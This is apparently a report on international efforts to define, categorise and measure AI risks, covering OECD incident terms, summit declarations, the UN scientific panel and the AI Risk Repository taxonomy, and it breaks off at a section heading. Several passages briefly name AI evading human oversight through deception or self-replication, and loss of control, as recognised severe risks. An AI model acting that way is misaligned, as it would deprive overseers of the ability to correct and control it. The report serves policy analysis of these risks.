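# International agreement on AI risk: categories, time horizons and how well each risk is measured

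## Why a common list of AI risks matters, and how to tell whether a risk is well measured

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) include harms that have already happened, such as scams and wrongful arrests, and others that have not, such as engineered pandemics and AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Since 2023, governments, international bodies and researchers have been trying to agree on what these risks are, when to expect each harm (its time horizon) and how strong the evidence for it is. Most of this work concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task. The most capable AI systems at a given time are called frontier AI. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), so a harm that affects one user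 in 100,000 would affect more than 10,000 people.

Agreement on AI risks has come slowly, partly because people disagree about the facts and partly because they use the same words for different things. It is easier to start by agreeing on what the words mean.

### One scam, five terms

*From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a post from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, describes how fraudsters convinced a woman that she was in touch with the actor Brad Pitt. They sent her AI-generated images and deepfake videos, which are synthetic footage of a real person doing or saying things they never did. They asked for small sums at first and then larger ones, and she paid 830,000 euros in total.

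A hazard is something that could cause harm but has not yet done so. Here, the hazard was fraudsters with a tool that could put a film star's face on a video. If the woman had grown suspicious before her first payment, the episode would have been a near miss. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, classes near misses as hazards too.

An incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm. The scam became an incident when the victim made the first transfer. She sent the money herself, so the scam counts only because the OECD definition includes harm to which AI leads indirectly.

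Harm is the damage done. Perset and Aranda sort it into four groups: harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. They treat financial loss as harm to property and psychological harm as harm to health, so this scam belongs in two groups. Only the financial loss comes with a figure. *Name it to tame it*, another OECD post, points out that psychological harm, unlike financial loss, is often hard to count.

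A risk is a possible future harm, considered together with its likelihood and severity. If one adult in 100,000 fell for a celebrity scam each year and lost 50,000 euros on average, the expected loss would be half a euro per adult per year. Both inputs are invented, and good real ones are hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-assisted scams are well documented but systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited.

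A taxonomy is a list of risks sorted into defined categories. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathers 1,725 entries from 74 existing lists and frameworks into one database. The Brad Pitt case would go under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation there. In another list, it might go under deepfakes, or under people's excessive trust in what they see on a screen. The repository also defines risk more loosely than the OECD does, as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence. An entry is therefore a harm that somebody thinks possible, with no estimate of how likely or how bad it would be.

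### What a shared list is for

Slattery and colleagues give "privacy" as an example of a term that frameworks define differently. In one framework it means that a model may leak personal details from its training data, and in another it means freedom from government surveillance. A company could fix the leak without doing anything about surveillance. "Systemic risk" also varies in meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of deploying AI widely across society, such as lost jobs, while the European Union's AI Act uses it for the large-scale harm that a general-purpose model might do.

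Loosely defined terms produce misleading statistics. Suppose two countries of equal size have exactly the same problem with AI fraud. In each, 10,000 people a year report an approach from a fraudster who used AI. Of these, 2,000 lose money: 500 to a deepfaked voice or face, and 1,500 to messages written by a chatbot. Country A defines AI fraud as any reported attempt and publishes the figure 10,000. Country B counts only completed frauds that involved a deepfake and publishes 500. A newspaper reader would conclude that A's problem is twenty times as large as B's. Adding the two figures gives 10,500, which doesn't match any real total, since the two countries together had 20,000 reported attempts, 4,000 people who lost money, and 1,000 who lost money to a deepfake.

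Trends can be misleading too. Suppose that next year fraudsters in both countries switch from written messages to cloned voices for half of the 1,500, and nothing else changes. A's figure stays at 10,000, while B's rises from 500 to 1,250, an increase of 150%. B's ministers might treat this as an emergency even though the total amount of fraud is the same.

*From deepfake scams to biased AI* reports that France recorded more than 130,000 online scams in 2023, 8% more than the year before. This total covers all online scams and does not show how many involved AI.

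The remedy is for every country to record the same few facts about each case, such as whether money changed hands and what the AI system did. A and B could then each work out the other's number. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, drew up a form for this for the OECD. They started with 88 criteria from four existing schemes, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept the criteria that appeared in at least three of the four, added some that supplied essential detail, and ended with 29. Seven are mandatory, and these include the type of harm, its severity and the link between the AI system and the incident. Perset and colleagues want countries to align before they build their own reporting schemes, because aligning them afterwards would be costly and inefficient.

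Even if countries use a common form and follow its definitions faithfully, their totals for serious incidents may not be comparable. Perset and Aranda let each country decide what makes an incident "serious". They also place harm to elections under critical infrastructure in countries that class elections that way, and under harm to communities in others.

Safety tests pose a similar problem. The United Nations panel found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions. Several governments set up a network of testing institutes in November 2024 to work on this. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that countries need shared ways to understand advanced AI because it crosses borders and languages. NIST, the United States' standards institute, reported that in one exercise members tested the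 same model, documented their methods and discussed how differences between them affected the results. They also ran the model on two separate testing platforms. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes another exercise, in which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The network has also completed a first guide to best practice, which AISI expects to make evaluations easier to compare.

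To compare their results, the institutes need a common definition of each risk as well as common methods. Tests of whether a model will write a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords) and whether it will imitate a voice could both appear in a results table under "fraud", but how often it refuses the first doesn't show how readily it will do the second.

A shared list also helps divide money and attention. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so they have little capacity to spare for repeating one another's work. The repository compiled by Slattery and colleagues divides AI risks into 24 subdomains. The average framework they reviewed covers eight of these, with a range of one to 20. With a common list, a funder can see when several programmes are studying the same subdomain.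 To choose between subdomains, the funder also needs estimates of likelihood and severity, which the repository does not record.

A common list also makes gaps easier to see. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from many AI systems interacting, such as collusion or a failure that spreads from one system to the next, and only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. A government that relied on a typical framework would have nobody watching for either risk, though the low percentages are not evidence that either is large. Other gaps are deliberate. For example, the United Nations panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, and readers can ask who covers those uses only after noticing that they are missing.

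### Objections to a single list

The people who write a list of risks decide what counts as one. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) observe in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* that taxonomies vary with the research team's priorities, the kind of system and the legal setting. They also think general taxonomies are too general to use without adaptation. Their example is schools, which tolerate more surveillance by legitimate authorities than society at large does, and where staff routinely share sensitive information with parents. A privacy category written for everyone therefore fits a classroom badly. Fraud also varies from place to place. The United Nations panel notes that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might run through mobile money platforms in a local language, and a category modelled on European bank transfers could miss it.

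Kennedy and Vargas Campos would keep the general lists, which they call "essential starting points", but want communities to rework them for their own use. They call this vernacularization, a word they borrow from the legal anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. This is a fair reply if each local category still maps onto a common one. Otherwise countries A and B still have no shared categories. A short compulsory core with optional additions would allow for both, roughly as the OECD does by making seven of its 29 criteria compulsory. But someone still has to choose the core. Slattery and colleagues left out documents in languages other than English because they lacked the resources to find and translate them, so anyone who builds on their database starts with the concerns of people who publish in English.

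Categories also go out of date quickly. All but five of the 74 documents in the repository appeared after 2020, and most of them concentrate on language models, with little on AI agents that act with limited supervision. Slattery and colleagues respond by updating the database. The original search and consultations yielded 43 documents, and later suggestions from experts had added 31 by December 2025. But when a category changes, this year's count is no longer comparable with last year's. Categories that describe the harm probably hold up better than categories that describe the tool. For example, "deepfake fraud" may not make sense as a category in 2035, but "money lost to impersonation" still should, whatever tools impersonators use by then.

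The third objection is that countries can cooperate without any list. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which parties agree on what to do without settling why. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute looks intractable, and they helped to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. In AI policy, a person worried about propaganda at the next election and a person worried about society's ability to reason over the next century could support the same rules on disinformation without either changing their mind.

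Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement has drawbacks. Nobody has worked out its limits, so it may break when circumstances change. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. If the drafting is sloppy, it can shrink to a phrase like "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. They therefore want these agreements tied to concrete policies, which common definitions help governments compare. Two governments can ban deepfake fraud for different reasons, but they cannot find out whose ban worked better if they count different things. The objection is much stronger against a common ranking of risks, on which governments may never agree, than against common definitions.

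### The evidence dilemma

Definitions take years to negotiate, but AI systems change within months. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that fail or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage in the meantime.

The United Nations panel uses the same term and puts more weight on timing. Governments need evidence for consequential decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to decide. UN News (2026), in its summary of the panel's findings, gives the slightly different reason that the technology may have moved on. These two problems call for different responses. The evidence may arrive after the harm has happened, or it may be sound but describe a system that hardly anyone still uses.

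Bengio and colleagues consider the dilemma most acute for the risks that scientists understand least. How a harm arrives probably matters too. Scams come in thousands of small cases, so if a government waits a year to act, more people are harmed, but it learns something from their cases. An engineered pandemic might offer no small cases to learn from.

The United Nations panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and its remedies include tracking how AI systems behave after release. Acting early can itself produce evidence if someone measures the results. However, the panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from codes of ethics to binding law, and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured.

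### Five questions to ask of any risk

How much a government can learn by waiting depends on how well the risk can be measured. In this report, that is called measurement maturity, and five questions give a rough estimate of it. The scale is a working aid for this report and has no official standing.

1. Does everyone define the harm in the same way? Countries A and B did not.
2. Is there a measure with known error? Every count misses some cases and includes some false ones, and it becomes usable once somebody has worked out roughly how many. Tests of AI models need outside checks for the same reason, since the companies under evaluation largely design the methods themselves, as the United Nations panel notes.
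3. Is there a baseline or denominator? Five hundred deepfake frauds mean one thing among 2,000 frauds and another among two million. A rise also means little to someone who does not know the trend before AI.
4. Does the measure predict harm in real use? A model may write a flawless scam message in a test and add nothing to what criminals already manage without it. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between performance in tests and in real use the "evaluation gap".
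5. Has anyone shown that a safeguard reduces the harm? It is not enough that companies have adopted the safeguard, or that it works in a laboratory.

Road deaths are well measured on all five criteria. Most countries count anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash. France used a limit of six days until 2005, but statisticians could compare its figures with its neighbours' by scaling them up a few per cent, because they knew roughly how many victims die between the two limits. Researchers compare police reports with hospital records and death certificates, so they know that the police miss some deaths, and far more in poor countries than in rich ones. Death rates can be calculated by population, distance driven or other denominators, and a country's rank can depend on the choice. Crash-test ratings have some predictive value, since people in cars that score well tend to fare better in real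 crashes. A seat belt cuts a front-seat passenger's risk of dying in a crash by about half.

It took most of a century of driving to learn all this. Deepfake fraud is at a much earlier stage, with many documented cases, an OECD definition that countries may depart from, and no good estimate of how many victims never report it. A poor score means we cannot yet tell from the evidence whether a harm is trivial or catastrophic, so it should not be read as a sign that the risk is small.

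No single kind of evidence on AI risks answers all five questions. Official assessments, in which scientists review the research for governments, show how much common ground exists. The main lists of risks show where their definitions agree and differ. Arguments and scenarios deal with harms that have not happened yet, and are only as reliable as their assumptions. Surveys of experts and forecasters give numerical estimates for such harms, but these rest on judgement. Incident records and public statistics count the harm that somebody noticed and reported. Tests of AI models measure what a system can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. Experiments with people compare those who use AI with those who do not. Studies of safeguards examine whether existing protections reduce any of the harm.

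## What governments and international scientific panels have agreed

Governments have signed joint statements on AI at four summits since November 2023. The number of signatories has tripled in that time, while the statements have become less specific about risk. Scientists have also written long assessments of AI for these governments to use. The assessments are much more detailed than the statements, but no government has to accept their findings.

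### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. The declaration contains no probabilities or dates, and it allows countries to classify risks according to their national circumstances, so it did nothing to make their statistics comparable. But the signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

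At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed on a more precise statement. It named two capabilities that could create severe risks: helping non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example through deception or self-replication. The ministers also agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk without added safeguards. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, separately promised to set thresholds for their own models.

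The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no common thresholds. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States had a new administration with new priorities. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts Vice President Kamala Harris's speech at the 2023 summit, which said the United States wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", with Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, in which he said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety".

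Both countries signed again in New Delhi in February 2026. ThePrint (2026) lists them among the signatories, along with China, Russia, France and the European Union. In total, 86 countries and two international organisations signed, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later. The declaration is nonbinding, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes its principles as inclusive, human-centric AI development. On risk, the signatories agreed that secure, trustworthy and robust AI is "foundational to building trust", which a government can endorse however seriously it takes the risk of losing control of AI.

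Governments may have accepted vaguer wording to get more signatures, but the hosts also had different aims. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, while India wanted to discuss who benefits from AI. Still, nothing signed since Seoul is as specific about severe risks as the statement that China declined to sign there.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments would discuss the panel's findings. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*.

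That consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 member states did not vote. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia because of that person's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Neither country was disputing a scientific finding, since the panel had not made any yet. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration the same month, so its vote looks more like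 opposition to a UN role in AI than to all international texts on the subject.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The main outcome was a summary of the discussions as the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, understood them. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence". Few delegations would object to the first two. As the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out, these are that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries benefit.

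In more than 1,500 written submissions sent in before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop, use and govern AI) first. Most other groups put safety first, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Tanner and colleagues also describe the United States and China building separate groupings. The United States signed a statement on AI opportunity with 34 other countries in June, then sent working-level officials to Geneva. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The two governments did reach a narrow agreement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Tanner and colleagues also summarise a policy dialogue from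 late July 2026, whose participants thought distrust between the two countries was holding back cooperation on AI. They expected little of substance from the General Assembly that autumn unless the two countries worked together on specific problems, such as how to respond when a freely downloadable model is involved in an incident.

### How three assessments are made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises existing research. It has more than 30 writers, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, and governments that nominate advisers cannot block a finding. The report contains no policy recommendations.

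Two features of this process affect how far readers can rely on it. First, the writers do not limit themselves to peer-reviewed studies, and Bommasani explains that they select sources by their own judgement of originality, impact and transparency. This lets them use recent work in a field where formal review is slow, but it makes the report's reliability depend more on who the writers are. Second, the reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which know more than anyone about frontier models but also sell them. The report names China but not the United States among the nominating countries, although many of the writers and senior advisers work at American institutions.

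The UN Secretary-General recommended the 40 members of the United Nations panel, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel had full discretion over what to write. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs chose to give no policy advice because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence.

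The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the members' terms began, and expects the first full report in 2027. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years over an assessment, which leaves time for extensive review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. AI changes too quickly for that schedule, but because the UN panel worked faster, fewer people have had the chance to check its report for mistakes.

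Governments also disagreed about how much say they should have over the panel. In the negotiations, the bloc of developing countries wanted a loose channel for governments to guide the panel, and richer countries opposed any such channel. The final design favours independence, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel has not made clear how it secures and demonstrates that independence. Ukraine's complaint about the Russian nominee shows why this matters. A reader who suspects that a member has a conflict of interest needs to know what the member declared and which parts of the text the member worked on.

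The third assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of China's annual internet summit in Wuzhen. Qiao (Renmin University of China), Zeng (Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance) and Ó hÉigeartaigh (University of Cambridge) led the work. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference's staff. Dozens of other organisations supplied material or comments, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the French non-profit SaferAI. The group based its risk analysis on published model tests, incident statistics and the judgements of experts and institutions. It presents the result as its own scholarly interpretation, which does not represent the position of any country.

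At the IPCC, governments also go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Bommasani writes that governments are not supposed to reopen the text in climate negotiations once they have endorsed it. No government has approved the AI assessments in this way. A British and an Indian minister each praised the *International AI Safety Report* in a foreword in 2026, but ministers who do so remain free to ignore its contents.

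The AI assessments overlap considerably in what they cover. Participants in the July dialogue thought the first two had helped bring international discussions of risk closer together, on topics ranging from biosecurity and cyberattacks to lost jobs and deepfake harassment. However, some of the same people worked on both. Besides Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The Chinese-led assessment also has links to the Safety Report. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter of the Safety Report and contributed to the World Internet Conference report. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the World Internet Conference report and informally reviewed the Safety Report. The UN panel and Qiao and colleagues both cite the Safety Report repeatedly.

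Agreement among all three is therefore weaker confirmation than three separate investigations would provide, but it is still some confirmation, because the teams answer to different institutions. Qiao and colleagues had plenty of well-documented harms to write about, such as fraud, but still gave a whole category to catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

### Three ways of describing the evidence

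Bengio and colleagues describe the strength of the evidence for each risk in prose. They separate risks with documented harms from those that are more uncertain but could be severe, and they point out what is missing. The evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes partly from security analyses by AI companies, which can see how people use their products but choose what to publish. On biological weapons, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices. That is a reason for caution, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the models do help.

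The United Nations panel lists subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". It gives seven examples:

- **Productivity:** whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy.
- **Jobs:** what shape the effects on the labour market will take, and how exposed people early in their careers are.
- **Chemical and biological misuse:** how large the risk from non-state groups is, and under what conditions somebody could cause a pandemic deliberately.
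- **Environment:** how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle, since nobody measures this in a standard way.
- **Supply chain:** the full effects of making AI, from mining and chip production to labelling data and disposing of hardware.
- **Governance:** whether laws, codes and other instruments work in practice.
- **Individuals and societies:** how millions of private interactions with AI add up to changes in civic life, social cohesion or shared knowledge.

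Some gaps in measuring AI risks would take much more work to close than others, which matters to a government deciding what research to fund. Companies could report electricity and water use to a common standard within a year or two if governments required it. Researchers studying how AI affects social cohesion would have to follow people for many years and would struggle to find a comparison group that does not use AI. No acceptable experiment could directly measure the chance of a deliberate pandemic.

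The list gives only examples, so the evidence on a subject it leaves out may still be poor. It omits loss of control, for instance, but the panel writes elsewhere that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

Qiao and colleagues use a table that sets evidence beside severity for five groups of risks. In shortened form, it reads:

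| Risks | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, growing fast; strong for fraud and cyberattacks | Substantial harm already |
| False or synthetic information | Still spreading; detection and tracing are unreliable | Substantial harm already, with wider reach |
| Failures in critical systems | More high-risk uses; rising danger of errors and overreliance | Harm increasing, with potentially large effects |
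| Long-term effects on work, education and thinking | Changes still emerging | Limited harm so far, but it accumulates |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | Mainly tests of capabilities and expert judgement; little real-world exposure | Some harm emerging; possible consequences severe |

The two separate columns help readers avoid mistaking weak evidence for a small risk, most clearly in the last row. But for false information and critical systems, the evidence column describes how the problem is developing rather than how strong the evidence is. As a result, the table doesn't show whether the research on false information is stronger or weaker than the research on failures in critical systems such as hospital software.

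### Grading a claim on the climate panel's scale

The IPCC has its authors rate the evidence for a finding separately from the agreement on it. They rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as low, medium or high. Both ratings inform the level of confidence they assign, which runs from very low to very high. Where they can put a probability on an outcome, they use a second set of fixed terms, in which "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

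Using two ratings distinguishes a question that few people have studied from one that many have studied with conflicting results. In ordinary prose, writers might describe both as "uncertain". A government should pay for more studies in the first case, and in the second it should probably ask why the existing ones disagree.

The UN panel cites studies that support the claim that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to develop a biological weapon. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, came to a similar view in London in April 2026. According to Qiao and colleagues, the scientists warned that AI's progress at tasks such as pathogen design was reducing the expertise required for misuse. Most of this evidence comes from tests and expert judgement, and little from observing people who tried to make a weapon,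 so a medium rating for the evidence seems fair. The groups agree, but they share members and sources, so their agreement also deserves no more than a medium rating. Overall confidence is therefore medium.

A slightly different claim is that AI has made a deliberate pandemic much more likely. A newspaper could report both claims under the headline "AI raises bioweapon risk", but confidence in this one should be low. A would-be attacker also needs materials, a laboratory, practical skill and a way to avoid being caught. The UN panel regards the extent of the risk and the conditions for such a pandemic as poorly understood. The evidence is therefore limited, and there is no agreed estimate of the risk.

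These grades are unofficial, and another reader might move either by a step. They would be easier to argue about than the original prose, because a critic would have to say whether the problem was the evidence or the agreement. But a low-confidence grade would not resolve the evidence dilemma, and a government might still reasonably pay for protection against a pandemic.

### Agreeing on measurement

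Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, organise the search for scientific consensus on AI policy. Bommasani argues that disagreement among AI researchers need not prevent this, because those who disagree about whether to prioritise near-term or longer-term risks can still support better measurement and agree on procedures for reducing their uncertainty.

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found broad agreement that people should judge the release of a publicly downloadable model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds to what is already possible with other tools. Experts still disagreed about how large that risk was.

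The argument has gained support since. In the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on research priorities for AI safety. Methods for assessing risk were one of the three main areas, and the participants did not have to rank the risks first. Similarly, participants in the smaller dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe generally agreed on the need for independent evaluators beyond the government institutes, and for more data on how people use AI in practice. The split in the submissions to Geneva is also less of an obstacle here than it looks, because a country that can test models for itself has gained both capacity and safety.

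But researchers who all want good measurement still disagree about what qualifies. Bommasani's paper describes one such dispute, over the several laws and policies that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The Biden administration, for example, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some researchers think such thresholds work if governments design them well, others think computation is a poor guide to risk, and a third group would use it only in combination with more direct measures of risk.

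Priorities also affect the choice of what to measure. Suppose a testing institute has money for one new test. It could test whether a model helps with pathogen design, or how well it translates medical information into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The UN panel describes a case in which patients were told, because of a machine translation error in Tigrinya, that they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics. Two experts could agree on how to run both tests and still disagree about which should come first.

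Bommasani's argument therefore works better for methods than for budgets. Experts can agree on what to compare a model with, how to report errors and what counts as a repeat of the same test. They can also agree in advance what a result would mean. If a sceptic and a worried colleague both write down which test result would change their minds, the test can narrow their disagreement. Otherwise each may read the result as confirming what they already thought.

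### What a consensus can leave out

Critics of the IPCC have long argued that the search for consensus pushes its reports towards outcomes that scientists can quantify and away from extreme ones. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because the IPCC did not think the science was good enough to estimate it. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but the range was easier to quote than the caveat. Its next assessment, in 2013, included an estimate for ice flow, and the top of the range was 98 centimetres by 2100.

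Bommasani admires the IPCC in other respects but accepts the criticism, and notes that AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks. An AI panel that published only what everyone accepted might say very little about loss of control, even if it covered scams at length.

The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. Readers cannot tell how many members support a statement like this, because the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. A finding that 25 of the 40 members support could look the same as one that all of them support.

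Joint statements by scientists have the opposite weakness. The signatures show who supports a statement, but people who disagree tend not to attend the meeting or not to sign, so the statement cannot show how common its view is among researchers. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including unauthorised self-replication and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Their agreement shows that the disagreement does not simply follow national borders.

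The IPCC has partial remedies. Its authors try to reach agreement through discussion and do not vote. When that fails, they can set out competing interpretations, and reviewers' objections go on the record. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, the British representative urged its members to agree on a procedure for managing differences of opinion and to publish it. The panel could also state how many of its 40 members support each main finding in the 2027 report, without naming them, to protect members whose governments dislike a conclusion. For example, if 38 members thought existing safeguards were inadequate and 22 expected a catastrophe without better ones, governments would learn more from those numbers than from the phrase "broad consensus".

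## How the main lists of AI risks compare

Counting the experts who support a finding is useful only if they have the same risk in mind. They may not, because dozens of lists of AI risks exist and each divides the subject differently. An entry in one list often has no exact counterpart in another, which *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes as a lack of interoperability.

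### A list made from 74 other lists

Slattery and colleagues built the AI Risk Repository to fit these lists into one scheme. Most of them work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Queensland. They released it in August 2024 with 777 risks from 43 frameworks, and their March 2026 edition has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

They began with a systematic search, in which researchers choose search terms and rules for including documents, then report how many documents they discarded and why. In April 2024 they searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers. They also followed up citations and asked experts to suggest missing documents. This gave them 17,288 records. Reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and put the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 7,945 records,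 when the last 50 were all irrelevant, and did not screen the other 9,343. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Only 21 of these came from the database search, so keywords alone would have missed more than half.

The team then copied each risk word for word from its source, with the page number, so users can check the entry. A broad heading such as "privacy risks" and a narrower item beneath it, such as leaks of sensitive information, count as separate entries.

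To sort the entries, Slattery and colleagues used a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They took an existing scheme, sorted entries into it, looked at what was left over, and changed the scheme until the leftovers had a place. Their starting point was a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and others, which had six areas. Most of the leftovers concerned unsafe or unreliable systems, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance. The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains, here with shortened names:

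| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
| 3. Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
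| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

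The method is quick, but the result depends on the starting scheme. The first six domains still closely follow Weidinger's six areas, and a team that had started from a taxonomy of workplace hazards, for example, would probably have ended up with different domains.

The scheme has also changed since its release. FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported that the first version had 23 subdomains, and the team later added multi-agent risks. Subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in the published paper but fraud on the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, so a reference to "4.2" alone could mean either.

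A more serious weakness is that one person coded each entry, discussing it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way.

### Who, whether on purpose, and when

A second scheme in the repository, the Causal Taxonomy, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional (the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal), and whether it arises before or after deployment, when people start using the system. Each criterion also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Voice cloning by a criminal to steal money, for example, is a human-caused, intentional, post-deployment risk.

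Of the risks they could code, Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%. Most risks (62%) arise after deployment and 13% before it, while the rest cover both periods or have no specified timing.

The timing question refers to the product's release, not to the calendar. A chatbot scam this week and an AI takeover in 2050 are both post-deployment risks, while training a model on stolen medical records last year created a pre-deployment risk. The 62% figure therefore doesn't show how soon anyone expects a harm, and a government that wants a list of risks for the next five years cannot get one by filtering the database.

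### Six lists side by side

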